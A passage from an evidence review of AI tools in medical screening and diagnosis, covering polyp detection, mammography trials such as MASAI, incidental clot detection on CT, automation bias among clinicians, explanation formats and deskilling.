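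It is less certain whether these adenomas matter. Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, argues that this is probably because a high rate reflects a careful inspection of the whole lining. Software that boxes tiny adenomas already on the screen can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough, since it can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the camera never passed.

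The letter also reinterprets a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors in that study found more adenomas overall when they used live marking, but they found adenomas of 6 mm or more, severely abnormal growths and invasive cancers less often. Their detection rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high without the tool. The letter suggests that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

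That would be a serious harm, but the evidence for it is weak. The study was observational, and although the letter describes the groups as well matched, patients with more advanced disease could have been more common in the group without the tool. The letter's argument that such low p-values make chance unlikely does not address this possible imbalance. Invasive cancers are often large and conspicuous, so it would be surprising if boxes around small polyps caused doctors to overlook half of the cancers. A randomised trial that counted large adenomas and later cancers would be a better test than one that counts all adenomas.

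### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

Screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with a tool called Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Transpara also marked suspicious areas, so the trial tested the combined effect of the sorting and the marks.

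Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert position paper. The tool's sorting rule can explain the lower workload. Readings would fall by 44% if about one examination in eight scored 10 and had two readers, and the rest had one. Recalls for further tests rose little, if at all. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

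The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly did so, as the upper end of the interval is an 18% rise.

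Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the same result under the headline of fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers against 93. The counts are correct, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The announcement also reports 27% fewer aggressive subtypes among the interval cancers, based on 43 cases against 59, a comparison that Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive only.

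Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity. The trial defined sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused symptoms. Finding such harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, exposes women to treatment that can't help them.

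In the trial, AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers). Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall in interval cancers would be less than half the number of extra cancers found. By this rough comparison, most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have been overdiagnosed. The position paper argues that a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If AI mainly brings diagnosis forward, later screenings should find fewer cancers in the AI group, whereas overdiagnosis would not cause such a fall.

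MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which is no longer the newest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%). The update therefore improved recognition only of cancers that radiologists already detect. Some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, so no version could find them all.

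### Routine use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of routine use, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tags an examination as normal if its suspicion score is below one threshold (56.7% of examinations) and prepares an alert if the score is above a second, higher threshold (1.5%). The radiologist sees the alert only after reading the mammogram unaided and judging it unsuspicious.

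With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, so the groups were not randomized. They used it more often for examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The published rates are estimates that adjust for this and for differences between pairs of radiologists. The adjustment changed the results a great deal. Before it, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and the cancer rate was only slightly higher with AI (6.4 against 6.0). As a check for bias, the team ran an analysis that should have found no effect. It found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran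 from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still account for part of the 17.6% difference.

Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with an interval that included zero. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still in situ. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in both studies, but the type of cancer that accounted for the increase differed.

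The German software also recorded how radiologists responded to its alerts. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Another radiologist read the same mammograms and would have found some of those cancers anyway. The record gives less information about whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, because a woman who is not recalled does not have a biopsy.

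Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. They still sent 8,032 of the tagged examinations to a group discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the accepted alerts. Some people want software to clear such mammograms without a radiologist, which is understandable given these figures.

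### Re-reading scans after the report

Radiologists looking for one problem can overlook another. A CT scan for cancer may also show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Several teams have run software on scans that radiologists had already reported, to find out how many of these clots the radiologists had missed.

In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) applied Aidoc's software to scans of 5,042 patients at a London hospital trust, taken from January to September 2022. The software flagged 93 scans. Radiologists confirmed a clot in 81 of them, including 11 that the original reports had missed. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) applied software from the same company to 1,534 heart scans taken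 in Israel between 2021 and 2023. It flagged 27 scans, of which 22 showed a clot, including 10 that the original reports had missed.

More than 80% of the software's flags were correct, but most of the correct ones marked clots that a radiologist had already reported, so the percentage makes the software look more useful for finding overlooked clots than it is. The table counts only flags that contradict the radiologist's report, because only these can reveal a clot the radiologist missed.

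| Scans re-read | Flags that contradicted the report | Real misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,534 heart CTs, Israel | 15 | 10 |
| 5,042 chest CTs, London | at most 23 | 11 |
| 11,913 CTs, United States | 337 | 49 |
| 25,104 chest X-rays | 5,289 | 35 |

The American figures come from an earlier study by Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues, which Radiology Business describes. The original reports had identified 79 clots, so radiologists missed more than a third of the known total. The X-ray study is *Artificial intelligence assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024). Its 35 misses, mostly lung nodules, are those that both an outside radiologist and the hospitals' own radiologists considered clinically relevant. That is about one X-ray in 700, which the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* gives as 0.1%.

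These studies measure false alarms much more reliably than they measure what the software misses. Ambrogio and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.4%, but they checked only 106 of the nearly 4,900 scans that the software had passed as clear and assumed that the rest contained no clots. They found three clots among the 106. If that sample was typical, the software missed well over 100 clots and its true sensitivity was below 50%. Two of the three were unusual cases, but even if only the third is counted, the sensitivity would be about 64%.

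Routine use in Dublin gives a similar figure. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) compares the last four months of 2022, before the hospital introduced the Aidoc software, with the same months of 2023. Reports of unexpected clots rose from 17 in 4,888 scans (0.35%) to 35 in 5,523 (0.63%). The software flagged 21 of the 32 clots on the scans it analysed, a sensitivity of 65.6%, and raised six false alarms. Some of the rise may also have come from radiologists looking harder for clots once the hospital had the software.

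In the Dublin study, doctors immediately changed the treatment of 40 of the 52 patients with an unexpected clot, from both periods combined, mostly by starting or increasing drugs that prevent clotting. These drugs can cause bleeding, so the change isn't necessarily an improvement, and doctors can't yet tell which patients it helps. The increase after 2022 was almost entirely in clots in smaller arteries, and all 10 clots missed in the Israeli reports were also in smaller arteries. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study in which most unreported clots shrank or disappeared without treatment, although almost a quarter of the patients had a growing clot or a new one. Brin and colleagues cite another in which AI detection of the smallest clots had no significant effect on short-term survival.

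For brain bleeds, software helps less when two people already read each scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) tested three tools on 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed a bleed. The tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed, but the second reader had caught 16 of these. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), a study of head injuries, the software found one bleed that the report had missed, but it gave 46 false alarms and missed 11 bleeds.

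Re-reading scans often turns up small, uncertain findings. *Worthwhile or Not?* (2025) used software to check brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. The software found 63 suspicious spots that the reports had not mentioned. Expert readers considered 14 of them certain aneurysms, 15 likely and 34 unlikely, and most were 2 to 4 mm across. Even a correct finding can lead to years of follow-up scans for an aneurysm that might never have caused harm.

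The least encouraging result was for lung nodules. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared software output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The two disagreed about the presence, number, size, type or position of nodules in 546 cases (84%), and an expert sided with the report in all but two of these. However, the radiologists had seen the software's output before writing their reports, so they could already have adopted any good suggestions. The expert also knew which reading came from the software. The study seems to have applied its own definitions loosely too, since two of its examples of serious disagreement are nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm, below the 6 mm it gives as the usual size for action. The 84% disagreement rate is therefore not an error rate, but the study gives little sign that the software was catching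 what these specialists missed.

Re-reading scans can help most when a missed finding is deadly and early treatment works. Since November 2024, a hospital in Ningbo, China, has used PANDA, an Alibaba tool, to look for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken for other reasons. The Decoder reports that PANDA analysed more than 180,000 scans and raised 1,400 alerts, of which about 300 required follow-up. Doctors diagnosed about two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. One of the hospital's doctors says in The New York Times' *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* that the tool undoubtedly saved these patients' lives. This may be true of some, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have been diagnosed in time anyway.

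### What each arrangement catches and what it costs

The table shows the estimated work needed for each additional true finding. The findings range from small adenomas to pancreatic cancers, so an arrangement that takes less work per finding isn't necessarily better.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Work for each extra finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marks during colonoscopy (Lagström and colleagues) | Patients with at least one adenoma | 8 colonoscopies with the tool, plus an unknown number of false boxes |
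| Marks after an unaided reading of a mammogram (Eisemann and colleagues) | Cancers that one radiologist had passed over | At least 11 alerts and about 3 recalls |
| Sorting combined with marks (MASAI) | Cancers found at screening | About 2 extra recalls in the interim analysis, with less reading overall |
| Re-reading for lung clots (London and Israel) | Mostly small clots | About 2 contradictory flags |
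| Re-reading of chest X-rays | Mostly lung nodules | About 150 contradictory flags |
| Re-reading for pancreatic cancer (PANDA) | Cancers, over half at an early stage | About 60 alerts and 12 follow-ups |

MASAI is the only one of these that found more while reducing the work, which it could do because each scan would otherwise have been read twice. A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan has no second reading to save. Sorting can still change the order of its queue, but that helps only if patients wait long enough for the order to matter. Diagnostic Imaging's *Prospective CT study adjunctive AI triage of intracranial hemorrhages* describes a prospective study of 9,954 emergency head scans in which sorting had no significant effect on the detection of bleeds or the time to a report. The London trust, however, took an average of 4.5 days to report a CT scan, so moving a scan that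 shows a clot to the front of its queue could allow treatment days earlier.

Sorting also produces disagreements that someone may have to resolve. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) reports a trial in which the software and the person reading the X-ray disagreed in about 30% of cases. The readers said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. Some patients whose flags they dismissed were later diagnosed with cancer, but the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the reader had clearly made an error.

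The effect of marks on reading time varies with the setting. AuntMinnie reports that a lung nodule tool cut the time radiologists in Rotterdam needed to read a chest CT by almost 15%, in a comparison of one year before its introduction with one year after, but the time for emergency scans rose by 7.1%. The reduction in mistakes can also be too small to measure where mistakes are already rare. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (2026) compared night shifts before and after a fracture tool was introduced. The share of patients called back fell from 0.22% to 0.18%, which could be due to chance.

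The software may also fail to examine a scan at all. In Dublin it failed to analyse 21.3% of eligible scans, partly because the hospital's system did not send it certain types of heart and neck scan. Three of the unanalysed scans showed a clot. A radiologist who saw no flag on them could easily have assumed that the software had checked them and found nothing.

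## Why clinicians follow wrong advice and miss what is not flagged

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It can lead clinicians to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to miss something the machine didn't flag, which they call an error of omission. A radiologist might recall a healthy woman because software marked a harmless spot on her mammogram, or assume a scan is clear because the software flagged nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation, where a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a display wrongly reports a fire, or overlook a real fire because no alarm sounded.

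A clinician can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases, and a doctor who would be right in 80% alone can't tell when the tool is wrong. The doctor will make the fewest errors by following it every time, and will still be wrong in 5% of cases. Following wrong advice is bias if the doctor had evidence against it, or could have found some with reasonable effort, and didn't use it. Many experiments measure only how often clinicians follow wrong advice, so they are better evidence of harm than of bias.

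Clinicians can also trust a tool too little, like the clinical officers in Nairobi who did not fully follow most of the red alerts that were sound. A remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious of the tool could worsen this problem.

### How a better average can hide harm

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians working alone are right in 80% of those 900 cases and in 60% of the other 100, which are harder. With the AI, they follow its advice in 90% of the cases where it is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. In the remaining cases, they do as well as they would alone.

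| Correct decisions | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 720 | 60 | 780 (78%) |
| Clinicians with the AI | 882 | 30 | 912 (91%) |

In the 900 cases where the AI is right, clinicians follow 810 suggestions and get 80% of the other 90 cases right, for a total of 882 correct. In the 100 cases where the AI is wrong, they follow 50 suggestions and get 60% of the other 50 cases right, for a total of 30 correct. Overall accuracy rises by 13 percentage points, but accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong falls from 60% to 30%.

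The same calculation works for other assumptions. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Clinicians follow it in a share r of those cases and a share w of the rest, and alone they would be right in shares s and t of the two groups. The change in overall accuracy is then:

a × r × (1 − s) − (1 − a) × w × t

The first term is the gain from correct advice (16.2 points in the example) and the second is the loss from wrong advice (3 points). If the clinicians followed every wrong suggestion, the loss would double to 6 points and the average would still rise by more than 10 points. With the original follow rates, the average improves as long as the AI is right in more than 62.5% of cases. So a trial that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether clinicians used the advice carefully or trusted it blindly.

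The clinicians gain 162 correct decisions and lose 30, but patients may still be worse off if the gains are minor corrections and the losses are missed cancers. The losses may also fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient, such as people with a rare disease that the AI handles badly. But the formula assumes that clinicians are as likely to follow wrong advice when they would have known the answer as when they wouldn't. If knowing the answer makes them less likely to follow wrong advice, they lose fewer than 30 correct decisions.

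### Planted errors in a diagnosis

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in a trial published in *NEJM AI*, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

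Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group exposed to errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

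These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because the second group also had three cases with correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, their scores on the other three must have differed by about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect was probably larger on those who read a wrong recommendation. But the comparison group had good advice, so the trial doesn't show how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done without ChatGPT.

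Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of false information from any source. A doctor who gets the same wrong suggestion from a colleague or a referral letter may do just as badly. The trial can't rule this out because every planted error came from ChatGPT. It needed a control group that received identical recommendations, errors included, under the name of a human specialist. If those physicians scored higher, the difference would measure the extra harm caused by the AI label. If they scored the same, the trial would have measured a general tendency to follow bad advice. It also needed a group that received correct advice under the specialist's name, to show whether physicians simply rely more on a specialist's advice.

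*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label, which supports the reply, although the study predates tools such as ChatGPT. Even if the reply is right, the practical problem remains, because an AI can give the same wrong advice in thousands of clinics. The researchers' post, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, adds that designers can change how an AI presents its advice, whereas nobody can regulate the advice doctors give each other.

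Doctors may also be harder to sway in a real clinic than in a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which only some physicians had the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups' notes, which did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about how doctors respond to an occasional wrong suggestion, because a few bad decisions would barely change the notes overall.

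### Trust carried over to the wrong case

An early experiment on mammograms shows how trust based on correct advice can mislead radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

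| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists could reasonably expect another, but they were wrong to rely on that record even when the image pointed to a different rating. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap it shows is larger than what the radiologists lost compared with working alone. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

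Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23.3% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each level had only three readers, so one unusually cautious or trusting reader could change the result a lot.

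Physicians can also keep trusting an AI after seeing evidence that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment (105 physicians), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second (118 physicians), the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

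| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: judged effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians could have discovered the error by comparing treated patients with different labels, who recovered equally often. But in the first experiment they followed the labels and treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. The physicians also left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how often they recovered without the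 drug.

That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. There, the physicians seem to have credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially for the patients they treated most.

The task was very artificial. The labels were the only information about each patient, and nothing suggested that the AI was untested, so it made sense to follow it at first. Vinas and colleagues recruited the participants online and took their word that they were doctors. The results also don't show that the physicians followed the labels because an AI had produced them. In an earlier version with members of the public, the researchers did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI, and participants made the same mistake. This again fits the argument of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In the first of the two physician experiments, the physicians'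 ratings of the AI's reliability also had no significant effect on how much they followed it.

### Less searching where nothing is marked

Researchers have more trouble studying failures to look, because they can't tell from a missed cancer alone whether the radiologist overlooked it or saw it and thought it harmless. Eye-tracking cameras can help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set had far more AI errors than routine screening would. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

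In the cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Many readers must have missed cancers that they had found without help six weeks earlier.

In the cases with a false mark, however, readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women with the tool than without it, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, the tool showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers relied on the tool in these cases as they did in the ones where it misled them, but here it happened to help.

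The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without the tool. AuntMinnie reports that they also looked at each point for less time in these cases, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. But the researchers' conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports this drop in time per point for cases with false marks.

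AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* concludes that readers' visual search narrowed. It probably did, but fixations per second fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have skipped the spot where the cancer was, which an average over the whole image would hide. Others probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. In that case, telling radiologists to look at the whole image wouldn't be enough.

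A narrower search can also be efficient when the AI marks the right places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they were better on average at telling cancers from healthy breasts, even though they looked at less of the breast. To judge whether a tool is safe, hospitals therefore need to know what happens in the cases it misses, since they can't tell from how much of the image radiologists search.

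### Haste, shared responsibility and anchoring

Time pressure may well make automation bias worse, since checking advice takes time, but the bias doesn't depend on it. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, and those exposed to planted errors still did worse. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give clinicians the same wrong advice under different time limits.

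Diffused responsibility is another possible cause. A clinician may check less carefully because the software has already checked, while the hospital relies on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. According to an issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions. This explanation is plausible, but the trials by Qazi, Dratsch and Vinas did not vary who was responsible, so they provide no direct evidence for or against it.

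Clinicians report different reasons for changing an assessment after seeing AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who changed a BI-RADS rating said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Unlike a second look at an overlooked spot, that trust gives a resident no new information about the image, and a resident who feels surer because of it will feel just as sure when the AI is wrong.

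Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer. If an LLM suggests pneumonia before the doctor has formed an opinion, the doctor may ask questions that would confirm pneumonia and skip those that might reveal a clot in the lung. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a tool that makes suggestions while physicians are still gathering information, and reports a sign of overreliance.

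Showing suggestions only after the doctor has formed an opinion would reduce anchoring, but it may also reduce the benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early suggestions improved diagnostic accuracy, while suggestions made after doctors had formed their hypotheses had little effect. The doctors most open to advice, who benefit most when it is right, are probably also the most harmed by wrong advice.

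### Explanations

If an AI explained its advice, clinicians might know when to reject it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using an earlier kind of model that interprets images. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in 13 US states assessed nine written cases between April 2022 and January 2023. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and explanations that highlighted parts of the image, but fell with deliberately biased models.

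University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the serious decline in performance, even though some explanations showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A highlighted area shows what influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out whether that area should have influenced it.

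LLMs can give explanations in words, which might be easier to judge. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some radiologists had no help, and the others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns show how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first one on its list. A range means the share depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

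| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

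Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, although listing several possibilities is normal clinical practice and ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses. They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but the table offers little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They followed correct advice slightly more often, and they also received more of it because GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step.

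Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage was no longer significant in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The figures for wrong advice are rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not in the same cases each time.

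Convincing explanations could also make errors more persuasive. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which fluent explanations reduced accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, though physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students, who had less experience to check the explanations against, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The physicians did better than those in Qazi's trial, possibly because the errors differed in subtlety. Experience may help doctors reject an explanation that contradicts what they know without helping them catch a mistake in a kind of case they have never seen.

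### Which countermeasures have measured benefits

A tool could also tell clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. The trial, registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician received six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, yellow or green light and an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families.

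The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a useful gain, though it could be quite small. This figure is an average over all six cases, with no separate results for correct and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues made physicians doubt good advice.

This matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. An average gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of 15.2 points on wrong advice and no change on correct advice. It could also mean a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of 4.8 on correct advice. In a clinic where the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, and the second would lower it by about 2.3.

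The planted errors may also have made the cues look more reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's answers, and other LLMs would probably notice many of the alterations. But when an LLM makes its own mistake, other LLMs may make the same one, because they learned from similar text. The light could then be green for a wrong answer, which might be worse than no light. The trial also can't show whether either cue would have worked alone, since all the physicians in the second group saw both the benchmark figure and the lights.

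Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to introduce, but its benefit is unproven. Every physician in both of Qazi's trials had received AI training, and in the first trial wrong advice still lowered their scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so it is unknown whether training reduced this effect. A 20-hour course also covers much besides spotting errors, so practice on the specific mistakes a tool makes might help more.

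AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists read the scan unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's output. The German breast screening software also showed its alerts only after an unaided reading, but the study compared it with reading without software, so it doesn't show that late alerts are better than marks shown from the start. Hospitals that buy AI to save time may be tempted to skip the unaided reading.

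Manufacturers could instead lower a tool's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. The Nottingham team recommends reducing missed findings first, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. But in their experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The team therefore wants fewer misses without more marks, which would require a more accurate tool as well as a lower threshold.

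## Whether clinicians lose skill when they work with AI

Automation bias affects what clinicians do while using a tool, but months of use may also change how well they work without it. Colonoscopy is well suited to studying this change because the adenoma detection rate is a standard measure of how well doctors search. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, from four Polish endoscopy centres, and other researchers dispute what that study means.

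### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of her patients before her hospital buys a polyp detector. A year later, she finds them in 24% of the patients she examines without it. Her ability may have faded, which is called deskilling, or she may search less carefully on days without the tool. A trainee may have a low rate because he never learned to find polyps by himself, which is called never-skilling. Either of them may also have picked up the tool's mistakes, which is called mis-skilling. Each explanation would need different evidence.

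| Change | What researchers would see |
|---|---|
| Lost skill (deskilling) | Results without the tool stay low long after the hospital removes it, and are also low in a formal test where the doctor tries her best |
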